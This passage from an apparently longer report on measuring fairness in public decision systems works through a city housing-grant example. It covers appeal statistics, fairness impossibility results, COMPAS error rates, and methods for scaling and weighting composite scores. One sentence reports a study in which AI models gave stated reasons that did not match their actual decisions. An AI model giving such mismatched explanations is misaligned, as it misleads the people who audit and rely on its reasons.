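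They also identified decisions that no simple rule could explain, which made up 2% to 33% of cases, depending on the magistrate. They traced every decision in a sample they checked by hand to a data error, charges from outside the county, or details from the hearing that the database omitted. Some apparent inconsistency therefore comes from faulty or incomplete records.

Where a court assigns cases at random, an auditor can compare judges without deciding which cases are alike, because the judges' caseloads should be similar on average. *Measuring Public Institutions and their Agents* (2026) does this for 120,483 American asylum applications, comparing each judge only with others who could have received the same case. It doesn't adjust for whether applicants had a lawyer, since some decided whether to get one after learning who their judge was. The city could likewise assign files to caseworkers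 at random to learn how much their decisions differ, but this wouldn't show which caseworkers are right.

### Information, hearings and appeals

Other parts of a fair procedure also have usable indicators, each with a known weakness. Promptness isn't one of Leventhal's criteria, but the council's text requires it for appeals.

| Attribute | Indicator | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of information | Share of sampled files with an error that could change the decision | Correct entries can still misdescribe a household |
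| Chance to be heard | Share of applicants who could answer the evidence before the decision | Officials may ignore what applicants say |
| Correction | Share of wrongful refusals that the office reverses | The office knows only about the errors that someone finds |
| Promptness | Share of decisions within the time limit, and the wait of the slowest tenth | A hasty refusal counts as prompt |

Universal Credit illustrates the weakness in the first row, because the system could record each wage payment correctly and still get a claimant's monthly income wrong. An auditor can also plant errors to see whether the decision-maker notices. When Roy and colleagues deleted the evidence for three required qualifications and asked models to mark what was missing, one model detected 26% of the deletions and another 87%.

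American health insurers publish unusually detailed figures on appeals because the law requires it. Many treatments need the insurer's approval in advance. In 2025, insurers in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older people, overturned 67% of the refusals that patients appealed (MedCity News, 2026). The figure was 47% in Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal insurance marketplace.

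It is hard to say which of these figures is best. A high reversal rate could mean that an insurer corrects its mistakes willingly, that it makes a lot of them, or that patients added evidence on appeal. The time limits are clearer. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* gives them as 72 hours for urgent requests and about two weeks for others.

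The city avoids part of this ambiguity by counting all wrongful refusals, whether or not the household appealed. To find them, it has to review a random sample of all refusals. Suppose half of the households that system C wrongly refuses appeal in time, and the office reverses 90% of those refusals. Correction is then 0.45, as in the original table. A supplier who counted only the households that appealed could advertise 0.90, the same as system A.

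### How fair a procedure seems

Organisational psychologists usually measure procedural justice by asking people about it. Colquitt, Scott and colleagues (2013) define it as the perceived fairness of decision-making and how consistent, accurate, unbiased and open to people's views it is. Colquitt's 2001 scale separates it from three other kinds of justice: fair outcomes, respectful treatment and adequate explanation. He tested the scale at a university and a car-parts manufacturer. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2014), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, tried it in the public sector and found signs that having a say may be a separate factor. An auditor who averages the answers to the procedural questions could therefore fail to notice that an office makes decisions carefully but gives people no say in them.

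The emphasis on having a say goes back to courtroom research by Thibaut and Walker in 1975. According to Colquitt's *Organizational Justice* (2012), people in a dispute thought a procedure was fair when they could voice their concerns to try to influence the result. More recent scales also cover software. *Perceived Fairness of the Machine Learning Development Process* (2025) includes traceability, the extent to which someone can track each step in building a system.

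Perceptions matter because people accept bad news more readily when they believe the process was fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says researchers have replicated this result in law, medicine and economics. This also gives an office a reason to make its process merely look fair, for example with friendly hearings that change nothing. Applicants also can't complain about a data error they never learn of.

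Like satisfaction, these ratings would probably rise with the grant budget, because successful applicants tend to give higher ratings. The city should report the ratings from successful and refused applicants separately and pay most attention to those from refused households. It should keep the ratings out of the score, because the council's conception of fairness concerns how the office treats people. Comparing the ratings with audited results may also reveal problems that either would miss alone.

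### A biased rule, applied perfectly

The office could deduct points from every household in one district and still score perfectly on consistency, if district counts as a relevant difference. Changing applicants' names would not change the results, and repeated runs would give identical answers. The access ratio would reveal the rule only if the district's population differed from the rest of the city in some protected characteristic.

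Fleisher's more extreme example is a system that rejects every college applicant. It treats similar people alike and leaves no gap between groups, but qualified applicants can rightly complain. One reply is that the system is unjust or harmful but not unfair. Fleisher answers that nobody would correct a rejected applicant who called it unfair. Whatever the problem is called, it can be found only by checking the decisions against the rules, or the rules against their purpose. Consistency should therefore never be the only procedural attribute in a score.

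### A lottery that ignores merit

An employer who fills jobs by lottery gives every applicant the same chance. The inequality from Dwork and colleagues compares chances, so the lottery satisfies it. Zemel's formula compares results, and a lottery that accepts half of applicants would score about 0.5 on it when each applicant is compared with many neighbours. An auditor would therefore rate the lottery as perfectly consistent if they compared chances before the draw, but no better than random if they compared results afterwards.

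Neither figure shows whether the lottery is fair. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge who decided a child-custody dispute by tossing a coin. The state's supreme court removed the judge from office. The parents were entitled to a judgement on the evidence. But when two households have equally strong claims and only one grant remains, more evidence can't help, and a draw is probably the fairest option.

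An auditor should ask what the office did before the draw. If it assessed need properly and drew lots only among people with equal need, the auditor should judge consistency by comparing people's chances within each level of need. A lottery held without that assessment fails on accuracy, even if everyone had the same chance. The city's measure compares results, so it would penalise even a justified draw, and the council should record such draws separately.

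### Few appeals

A low appeal rate may mean that people accept the decisions, or that they don't know how to appeal, don't have time, or expect to lose. In 2024, Medicare Advantage patients appealed only 11.5% of refusals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part, so insurers fully or partly reversed about 9% of all refusals. Nobody knows how many of the rest were wrong, though they were probably sounder on average, since people with strong cases have more reason to appeal.

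Satisfaction is an unlikely explanation. Fierce Healthcare reports a KFF poll in which 73% of patients called insurers' delays and denials a major problem. Appeal rates also vary a lot between companies: in 2022, the average was about 10%, but Cigna's rate was 50.4%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*. Differences in the refusals themselves and in how easy it is to appeal may both explain part of that gap.

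The city can tell whether people accept refusals or are deterred from appealing by reopening some refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose two offices each have 20 appeals from 1,000 refusals. If reviewers find one error in 100 unappealed files at the first office and 25 in 100 at the second, the low appeal rate is reassuring only at the first. The city should also ask refused households whether they knew they could appeal. The appeal rate itself shouldn't raise or lower the score, because an office could then improve its result by discouraging appeals or inviting hopeless ones.

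### What to record when a number won't do

Some procedural attributes are hard to count. A count of hearings doesn't show how carefully an official listened, and an official who has already decided may still follow every step. Consistency also doesn't cover everything the law means by treating people as individuals. Binns distinguishes treating similar people alike from individual justice, which requires a decision on the facts of each case.

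An office can still keep evidence that others can examine. To check for self-interest, it can record who decided each case and what connections they declared. To check for prejudgement, it can keep dated drafts, which would show whether an official wrote the refusal before the hearing. To check whether officials listened, it can require written reasons that answer the applicant's main point, and have outsiders read a sample. It should present the outsiders' findings in words beside the score.

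Roy and colleagues propose a similar record for hiring software, covering the model's assessment of each qualification, its stated reasons, the rules in force, and who had permission to change them. They also found that models often gave reasons that didn't match their decisions. An auditor can therefore check the written reasons, but can't treat them as proof of why the model made a decision.

The record should also distinguish exceptions from findings. If a manager waives the income limit for a family in an emergency, the file should record a waiver, not that the family met the limit. Otherwise an auditor may compare that family with a household that was refused at the same income, and count a justified exception as inconsistency.

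## Checking whether the measures can all be satisfied together

Before setting any weights, the builder of a score should check whether a system could get full marks on every indicator at once. Several of the most common group gaps usually can't all be closed together, however carefully the system is designed, because the arithmetic rules it out. A few figures about the population are enough to show the conflict.

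### One equation for four rates

Suppose the city also buys software that looks for mistakes in housing applications. An officer checks each application that the software flags, which delays the household by two weeks. A mistake that nobody catches may lead to the wrong decision. Four quantities describe the software's results in one group:

- The base rate, p, is the share of applications that contain a mistake.
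- The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged applications that contain a mistake.
- The false negative rate, FNR, is the share of applications with a mistake that the software doesn't flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of correct applications that it flags anyway.

Out of N applications, pN contain a mistake, and the software rightly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For each right flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the number of correct applications it flags. Dividing that by all the correct applications, (1 − p)N, gives

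FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to show that some fairness criteria are incompatible. Any three of the quantities determine the fourth, so if two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

Suppose groups P and Q each send in 1,000 applications, with a base rate of 0.5 in P and 0.3 in Q. The software has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups.

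| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a mistake | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 240 |
| Correct applications | 500 | 700 |
| Of these, flagged | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.086 |

A household in P that filled in the form correctly is more than twice as likely to wait the extra two weeks as one in Q, although the software is equally reliable for both groups on the other two measures.

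*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives two exceptions, equal base rates and a perfect classifier. The second is slightly too strict, because software that never flags a correct application has a false positive rate of zero in both groups. All three rates can then be equal even if the software misses half the mistakes in each group.

### The same problem for risk scores

Many tools give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for such tools. Calibration within groups means that, of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7, 70% have the predicted outcome. Balance for the positive class means that people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same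 for people who don't.

Their proof is short. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to

x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rate p differs between the groups, that is possible only with perfect prediction, where y = 1 and x = 0. If the base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions, but equal base rates don't guarantee that it will. One way to meet them is to give everybody the base rate as their score, although this doesn't distinguish between individuals. The theorem applies to both human judges and software.

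*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) reports that researchers on educational and employment tests had found similar conflicts in the 1960s and 1970s. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify a system as fair, even when base rates are equal, because groups that match on every listed comparison can still differ on another. This result depends on a very demanding idea of fairness, in which any remaining difference between the groups' data counts against the system. Applicants in one group may be older on average, for example, but whether that difference matters depends on the conception of fairness being used.

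### How much of the COMPAS gap was arithmetic

In the COMPAS dispute, Northpointe relied on predictive value and ProPublica on error rates. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* includes the counts needed to apply the equation.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% |
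| FPR | 45% | 23% |

For all defendants together, PPV was 61% and FNR was 37%. If COMPAS had achieved the same figures for both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants, according to the equation. The gap would have narrowed only from 21 points to 16.

The gap can still cause harm. Chouldechova considers a sentencing rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not have reoffended, the average difference in penalty between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a high-risk rating added 12 months, then with the 21-point gap, black defendants who would not have reoffended would receive about two and a half months more, on average, than their white counterparts.

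Errors in the data also affect one side's standard more than the other's. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in assembling the data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates.

### A ceiling on the composite score

An auditor might try to avoid taking sides by including all three measures in one score. Suppose they give the application-checking software a mark for each of FPR, FNR and PPV, with 1 meaning that the groups have equal rates, and average the three marks. Each mark could be 1 minus the difference between the groups' rates, or the lower rate divided by the higher. The table compares the original software with four other versions. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for P.

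| Version | FPR | FNR | PPV | Score from differences | Score from ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.20, 0.09 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Equal error rates | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Equal FPR and PPV | 0.09, 0.09 | 0.66, 0.20 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Flags every application | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Catches 1% of mistakes | 0.003, 0.001 | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.9995 | 0.81 |

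No version gets a perfect score, and none could unless the base rates were equal or there were no false positives. Worse, when the score is calculated from differences between the groups' rates, the version that catches almost nothing scores best, because rates close to zero can't differ by much. When the score is calculated from ratios, software that flags every application scores better than the original.

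The ceiling also depends on the population. In a second city, with base rates of 0.50 and 0.45, software with the same PPV of 0.8 and FNR of 0.2 would score 0.94 from ratios instead of 0.81. If the pass mark were 0.9, the second city would get its certificate and the first would not, even though the software has the same PPV and FNR in both. Ranking the cities by score would therefore partly reflect differences in their base rates.

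The weights also affect who bears the errors. When the score uses differences and equal weights, the original scores higher than the version with equal error rates. If the auditor gives FPR half the weight and the other two measures a quarter each, the original scores 0.943 and the version with equal error rates scores 0.958. A supplier who followed the new weights would delay 140 correct applications in Q instead of 60, and no household in P would be better off. The version with equal FPR and PPV delays 43 correct applications in P instead of 100, but it misses 329 mistakes in that group instead of 100. Somebody who sets a weight of 50% may not realise that they are choosing between delays and wrong decisions for particular households.

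Rahman and colleagues show how weights affect a model trained on COMPAS data. They combined a measure that compares similar individuals with one that compares outcomes between groups. When they lowered the weight on the individual measure from 0.9 to 0.1 and raised the weight on the group measure from 0.1 to 0.9, the individual measure fell from 0.76 to 0.68 and the group measure rose from 0.89 to 0.94. Their model was right more than 92% of the time, whereas ProPublica found that COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly 61% of the time. Information about the outcome may have leaked into the model's inputs, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

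There is a way to calculate how much unfairness a system has to distribute. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, prove that a particular weighted sum of the gaps in calibration and balance equals

mean squared prediction error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

This is called the total unfairness budget. In the example, P accounts for 62.5% of the applications with mistakes and 41.7% of the correct ones. The budget is 0.028 for the original software, 0.032 for the version with equal error rates, and 0.050 for each of the two useless versions, which do badly here, unlike in the simple average.

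Elzayn and Goldin also ran standard fairness methods on the COMPAS data. Methods that reduced one gap tended to widen another and to increase the total, because they made the predictions less accurate. Better predictions shrink the total, so a builder who reaches the ceiling should look for better data before adjusting the weights. The budget isn't a fairness score in itself, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Elzayn and Goldin also say that it doesn't settle which division of unfairness is acceptable.

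### Close enough to equal

Few people would insist on exactly equal rates. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners often accept a difference of a few points, and that many systems can then satisfy the supposedly incompatible criteria. Kleinberg and colleagues had shown that satisfying the criteria even approximately requires roughly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, but base rates can differ a good deal and still count as roughly equal.

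With a tolerance of five points on each measure, the application-checking software can pass. Suppose PPV is 82.5% in P and 77.5% in Q, and the software misses 36% of mistakes in P and 31% in Q. The false positive rates are then 13.6% and 8.6%, so every gap is within five points. The drawback is that the software misses about a third of mistakes instead of a fifth.

Bell and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of all combinations of FPR and FNR that are compatible with a given tolerance, using overall accuracy in place of PPV. For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a tolerance of five points, the share is 75%. This figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes software that is wrong half the time.

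Bell and colleagues' tests on five real datasets had mixed results. In Taiwanese loan data, where the base rates were 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men, they could meet the criteria however many people they selected. In results from a Ukrainian-language exam, with base rates of 4.3% and 10.7%, they found no solution. The successes show only that a suitable selection exists, because the researchers used the true outcomes to search for it. A developer has to find one without knowing the outcomes.

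Satisfying the measures approximately is still sensible when base rates are close. The builder should set the tolerance before seeing the results, and require a minimum level of performance so that software can't pass by doing nothing.

### An index of disagreement

If metrics conflict, an auditor could try to report by how much. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* offers the Fairness Disagreement Index for this purpose. It rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1, then compares the metrics in pairs. For each pair, D is the average difference between their rescaled values across the groups, and R is the average difference between the ranks they give the groups. The index is the average over all pairs of

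αD + (1 − α)R

with α set to 0.5.

The study tested two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace, on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs. The task was to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Since the collection doesn't record race or sex, the study sorted people into four groups by the first letter of their names. An index of zero would mean complete agreement, and values above 1 are substantial disagreement by the study's standard. The index ranged from 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and from 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, depending on how similar two faces had to be to count as a match.

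These figures are hard to trust. In the study's table of example results, accuracy and both error rates rank the four groups in the same order from best served to worst. But high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad, and the published formula doesn't reverse either scale to make them match. Applied to that table as written, the formula gives about 0.91, but it gives about 0.02 if accuracy is reversed first.

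The untested 50:50 mix is another problem. With four groups, R can reach 2 while D can't exceed 1, so equal weights don't give the two parts equal influence. On the same table, again without reversing accuracy, the index is 0.57 when α is 0.9 and 1.25 when α is 0.1. An auditor would do better to publish the gaps separately.

### When fairness requires only one of the measures

The impossibility results matter only to someone who wants to satisfy all the measures at once. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp take them as a reason to justify a conception of fairness first and then use it to choose the metric, as they do with false positives in lending. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly matches measures to uses. For a test that only triggers a second look, equal false negative rates may matter most. For detention, equal false positive rates matter most, since a false positive means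 locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's risk score needs calibration.

This reply is better when the conception selects one measure, but sometimes it doesn't. A court could reasonably want a risk score to mean the same thing for everyone and also want innocent people of every race to face the same risk of detention. It then has to choose how much of each to give up, and it should state that choice openly instead of leaving it implicit in a weight.

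The council's conception for the housing grant avoids the conflict. Access compares only the share of eligible applicants who get a grant, so differences in how many applicants are eligible don't prevent a perfect ratio. The equation doesn't include consistency or correction.

The conflict could return if a councillor proposes that the groups' overall grant rates should also be equal. Suppose 60 of every 100 applicants in one group are eligible and 40 of every 100 in the other, and half of the eligible households in each group get a grant. The overall rates are then 30% and 20%. The office could equalise them only by giving grants to ineligible households or by abandoning equal access. For much the same reason, Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, advises checking base rates before relying on equal selection rates. The council should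 reject the proposal, or change its conception of fairness and accept that no system will get a perfect score.

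## Setting scales and weights

A weight has no definite meaning until the scale is set. If a councillor proposes that access should count for half of the score, somebody still has to decide what counts as a large difference in access. The scale sets the size of a step on each indicator, and the weight sets how much each step counts towards the score. Someone who treats the choice of weights as political but the choice of scales as technical can therefore make a value judgement without noticing.

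### Three kinds of scale

Min-max scaling gives the worst system in the comparison 0 and the best 1, and places the others between them:

scaled value = (x − worst) / (best − worst)

The European Commission's guide describes it as a commonly adopted method. To calculate z-scores instead, the builder subtracts the average from each value and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread, so an average system gets 0 on every indicator.

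Fixed goalposts use the same formula as min-max scaling, but the builder chooses the two end points in advance, regardless of which systems are being compared. The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare health, education and income across countries, scores life expectancy between goalposts of 20 and 85 years.

The city's figures already run from 0 to 1, so goalposts of 0 and 1 leave them unchanged. The table shows four scales, all with equal weights. A point is 0.01 on the original figures.

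| Scale | One point of consistency, in points of access | One point of correction, in points of access | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.667 | 0.469 | 0.476 |
| Z-scores | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.30 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Goalposts of 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.827 | 0.820 | 0.767 |
| Goalposts of 0.5 and 1, except 0 and 1 for correction | 1 | 0.5 | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.717 |

The middle columns give exchange rates, which show how much of one attribute makes up for losing a point of another. The access ratios run from 0.60 to 0.95, a range of 35 points, while consistency runs from 0.84 to 0.98, a range of 14. Min-max scaling converts both ranges to 0 to 1, so 14 points of consistency count as much as 35 points of access, and one point of consistency is worth 2.5 points of access ratio. That rate comes from three suppliers happening to have similar consistency figures, not from a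 decision by the council. On the original figures, these nominally equal weights amount to about 23% for access, 58% for consistency and 18% for correction.

If indicator i has weight wᵢ and its scale covers a range rᵢ, then one point of i makes up for

(wᵢ / rᵢ) ÷ (wⱼ / rⱼ)

points of indicator j. Halving an indicator's range has the same effect as doubling its weight. The OECD handbook warns that min-max scaling can inflate an indicator whose values lie close together, and that a single extreme value can distort the scale. If all the systems have the same value, the formula divides by zero. Wong, Das and Dhami (2026), in *The Token Efficiency Index*, a score for how efficiently organisations spend money on AI, give everyone 0.5 in that case. Under that rule, three perfectly consistent housing systems would each get half marks for consistency.

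The top goalpost is usually more obvious for fairness than for many other subjects. It is 1 for the access ratio, consistency and correction. The bottom goalpost is harder to choose. Zero is the lowest possible value, but 0.5 is also defensible for consistency, because random decisions can produce a consistency of about 0.5. The bottom for access could also be 0.5, where one group has half the other's chance. With both of these bottoms at 0.5, system C comes first, even though the weights are still equal.

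### A fourth system changes the winner

Suppose another supplier submits system D, which has an access ratio of 0.70, consistency of 0.50 and correction of 0.60. System B is better on all three attributes, so nobody would choose D. The city then repeats its min-max calculation with equal weights.

| System | Score before D entered | Score after D entered |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.469 | 0.705 |
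| C | 0.476 | 0.611 |
| D | | 0.206 |

B moves from last place to first, although A, B and C have not changed. D's poor consistency stretched the range from 14 points to 48, so B's figure of 0.84, which was the worst and scored 0, now scores 0.71. A already had full marks for consistency and couldn't gain. One point of consistency is now worth only 0.73 points of access.

Z-scores have the same weakness, because a new system changes both the average and the standard deviation. With D included, B gets 0.41, A 0.30 and C 0.18. A supplier who understood this could enter a deliberately bad product to help a good one.

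Builders of large indices sometimes limit the effect of extreme values by trimming them. According to the OECD, the Environmental Sustainability Index moves any value beyond the 2.5th or 97.5th percentile to that percentile. A city with only four systems can't trim much. Fixed goalposts remove the problem, because D's value then affects only its own score (0.600 with goalposts of 0 and 1). They also let the city compare this year's scores with last year's, whereas on a min-max scale a new best or worst value means recalculating the old scores.

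Relative scales, which score each system against the others, make sense when nobody knows what a good result would be. That is a weak reason to use them for fairness, because if every system on the market discriminates, the least discriminatory one shouldn't get full marks.

### Equal weights

Most composite indicators use equal weights, according to the OECD, which adds that this isn't the same as having no weights. Builders often choose equal weights because they lack evidence or agreement for anything else. Equal weights are also easy to explain, and nobody has to defend a preference for one attribute over another.

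But the builder still has to decide what to weight equally. *Nation-based peer assessment of Europe’s Sustainable Development Goal performance* describes an index of progress towards the United Nations' goals in which each of the 166 indicators has the same weight. Since 57 of them concern the environment, it gets 34% of the total weight. Adding ten more environmental indicators would raise that share, even if nobody had decided that the environment had become more important.

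The housing grant has the same problem on a smaller scale, because its distribution branch has one attribute, access, and its procedure branch has two. Weighting the three attributes equally gives procedure two-thirds of the total weight, while weighting the two branches equally gives access 50% and each procedure attribute 25%. On the original figures, A ranks first with equal attribute weights (0.827, against 0.820 for B), but B ranks first with equal branch weights (0.820, against 0.813 for C and 0.770 for A).

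### Asking experts

In budget allocation, each expert divides 100 points among the indicators, and the builder averages the results. The method is quick and easy to follow. The World Health Organization surveyed experts for the weights in its 2000 index of health systems, then rounded them. The OECD recommends the method for at most 10 to 12 indicators, because people struggle to divide points consistently among more. It also warns that experts may give more points to whatever seems most urgent. For example, an expert who has just read about a scandal over appeals might give more points to correction.

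Averaging experts' weights can also put first an option that none of them ranks first. Suppose one expert gives access 80 points and the other attributes 10 each, while another gives access 10 points and the others 45 each. On the original figures, C comes first under the first expert's weights and A comes first under the second's. Averaging the weights gives 45, 27.5 and 27.5, which puts B first. B is second on both experts' lists, so it could be a reasonable compromise, but they might prefer to discuss their disagreement before averaging.

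It is also hard to decide who counts as an expert. The OECD suggests that specialists in biodiversity, not just in birds, should weight the parts of a biodiversity index. For the broadest political choices, such as how to weigh the economy against the environment, it says the experts are ordinary voters. By that reasoning, a lawyer or statistician has no special authority to decide how much access should count relative to correction.

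In the analytic hierarchy process, participants compare attributes instead of assigning them points. For each pair, a participant says which attribute is more important and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9. The builder puts the answers in a table and uses a standard calculation from matrix algebra to find the weights that best fit them. If a councillor says that access is three times as important as each of the other two attributes, and that those two are equally important, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With these weights and the original figures, C scores highest at 0.840, followed by B at 0.820 and A at 0.736.

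The answers can be checked against each other. Someone who thinks access is three times as important as consistency, and consistency twice as important as correction, ought to say that access is six times as important as correction. The method uses a ratio to measure how far the answers depart from such agreement, and a common rule is that the ratio should be below 0.1. The number of comparisons grows quickly, from three for three attributes to 28 for eight.

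The main weakness of the analytic hierarchy process is that respondents judge the relative importance of attributes without reference to their scales. The councillor's answer, "three times as important", therefore gives two quite different policies depending on the scale used. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on the original figures, one point of consistency is worth a third of a point of access. With the same weights on the min-max scale for A, B and C, it is worth 0.83 of a point.

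### Swing weighting

Swing weighting asks participants to judge each attribute over the range of its scale. The participant imagines a system that has the worst value on every attribute, here an access ratio of 0.60, consistency of 0.84 and correction of 0.45. They then choose one attribute to improve to its best value. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and the participant rates the other swings against it. Each attribute's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings.

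Suppose a councillor gives 100 points to raising access from 0.60 to 0.95, 80 to raising correction from 0.45 to 0.90, and only 20 to raising consistency from 0.84 to 0.98, because even the worst system is fairly consistent. The weights are then 0.5 for access, 0.4 for correction and 0.1 for consistency. With these weights on the min-max scale, B scores highest with 0.625, followed by C with 0.543 and A with 0.500.

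When D enters, the swing in consistency grows from 14 points to 48, so the councillor has to rate it again. If they still value each point of consistency the same, the rating should rise from 20 to about 69. A, B and C then stay in the same order. D caused the reversal because the weights stayed the same while the ranges changed.

The questions are hard, though. People tend to answer according to an attribute's general importance and adjust too little for the size of the swing. A councillor who feels strongly about consistency might rate it highly even if all the systems scored within two points of one another on it. The person running the exercise should therefore translate the answers back into exchange rates and ask whether the councillor accepts them.

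### Asking the public

Opinion polls are cheap and give the people affected a say. The OECD points out that polls usually measure how worried people are about an issue, because the public finds it easier to say whether a problem concerns them a lot or a little than to divide 100 points among several problems. But people can be very concerned about something without being willing to give up much else for it.

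Some surveys, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, directly ask people to rate the different dimensions of life. *Weight Constrained DEA Measurement of the Quality of Life in Spanish Municipalities* notes that importance varies from person to person, which makes any single set of weights controversial. In a survey of the whole city, households that have never needed a grant would greatly outnumber those that have, so the city should at least report applicants' answers separately.

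In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, respondents choose between whole scenarios instead of saying how important each attribute is. A statistical model then works out what trade-offs would explain their choices. The method needs many respondents and many choices, and the results can depend on how the survey frames the scenarios. But the weights it produces represent trade-offs, which is how the formula will use them.

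### Letting the data set the weights

Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of indicators that varies most across the systems. When several indicators measure the same thing, this can prevent double counting. However, the OECD says that the resulting weights correct for overlap and don't measure importance. The weights also depend on technical choices. In the OECD's example, an index of technological achievement in 23 countries, university enrolment gets a weight of 16% under one method of extracting the components and 2% under another.

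For fairness, the results can be absurd. Among A, B and C, systems with better access tend to have worse consistency and correction, so the main component gives access the opposite sign from the other two. Using that component directly as a score that rewards consistency and correction would penalise a system for treating the groups more equally. Three systems are far too few for this analysis, but even with more data, the way attributes vary wouldn't be a reason to value them.

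*The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* describes a hybrid method in which experts set a minimum and a maximum for each weight, and an optimisation then picks the weights within those limits that best separate the units in the index. The limits keep the weights compatible with the concept being measured, but it is unclear why a fairness score should separate systems as much as possible if they are about equally fair.

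Benefit-of-the-doubt weights give each system the weights that suit it best. For system o, a computer solves

score of o = max Σᵢ wᵢxᵢₒ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢxᵢⱼ ≤ 1 for every system j

with no negative weights. The constraint prevents any system from scoring above 1 under the weights chosen for o. A country or supplier can hardly complain of unfair weights, since any others would have given it the same score or a lower one.

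But many units can find weights that make them look good. Wong and colleagues found that 7 of their 39 organisations got a perfect score, several by putting nearly all the weight on a single measure. In the housing case, A, B and C would all score 1, so the method couldn't choose between them. The method also weakens requirements, because a supplier can leave an attribute out of its own assessment. Even D would get 0.83 by giving no weight to consistency, its worst attribute.

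The weighting method can change rankings considerably. In the OECD's technology example, switching from equal weights to the analytic hierarchy process moves South Korea from fifth to second and the Netherlands from sixth to eleventh.

### Inferring weights from choices

If people find it hard to state their weights, a builder can try to infer them from their choices. Suppose a councillor prefers C to B on the original figures. C is ahead by 13 points on access and 6 on consistency, but behind by 35 on correction. Equal weights would favour B, because C's combined lead of 19 points is smaller than its 35-point deficit, so this choice rules out equal weights for that councillor. Each further choice narrows the range of possible weights.

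Hiranandani, Narasimhan and Koyejo (2020), in *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation*, turned this idea into a procedure for fairness metrics. They assume that a person judges a system by

cost = (1 − λ) × (weighted errors) + λ × (weighted gaps between groups)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts against accuracy. The person sees two systems at a time and says which is better. In some pairs, each system treats all groups identically, so there are no gaps and the answers reveal only the weights on errors. In other pairs, one group gets a trivial system that gives everybody the same answer. This makes it clear in advance which group has the higher rate of each error, and the answers reveal the weights on the gaps. A final search finds λ by repeatedly narrowing the range in which it can lie.

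The procedure tolerates mistaken answers when two systems are almost equally good, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to the number of unknown weights. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, it would still take several hundred comparisons at the precision Hiranandani and colleagues used. They tested it on simulated respondents, each of whom had a hidden metric of exactly the assumed form. The procedure recovered the weights closely. On each of four datasets, it ranked 100 models almost exactly as the hidden metric did, and did so better than default metrics such as equal weights.

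This shows that the procedure can find people's weights if they have them. People may not have settled weights, though, especially since some of the questions are bizarre. A councillor may have no firm opinion about a system that gives a grant to everyone in one group, and their answer may be a poor guide to how they would judge realistic cases.

*Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) includes a test on ten people. For nine of them, the inferred weights predicted more than 85% of their choices in 15 further comparisons. The result is encouraging, but the weights concerned two kinds of correct prediction, not fairness, and the test had no baseline to show how well a simpler guess would have done.

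### Giving weights to opposing groups

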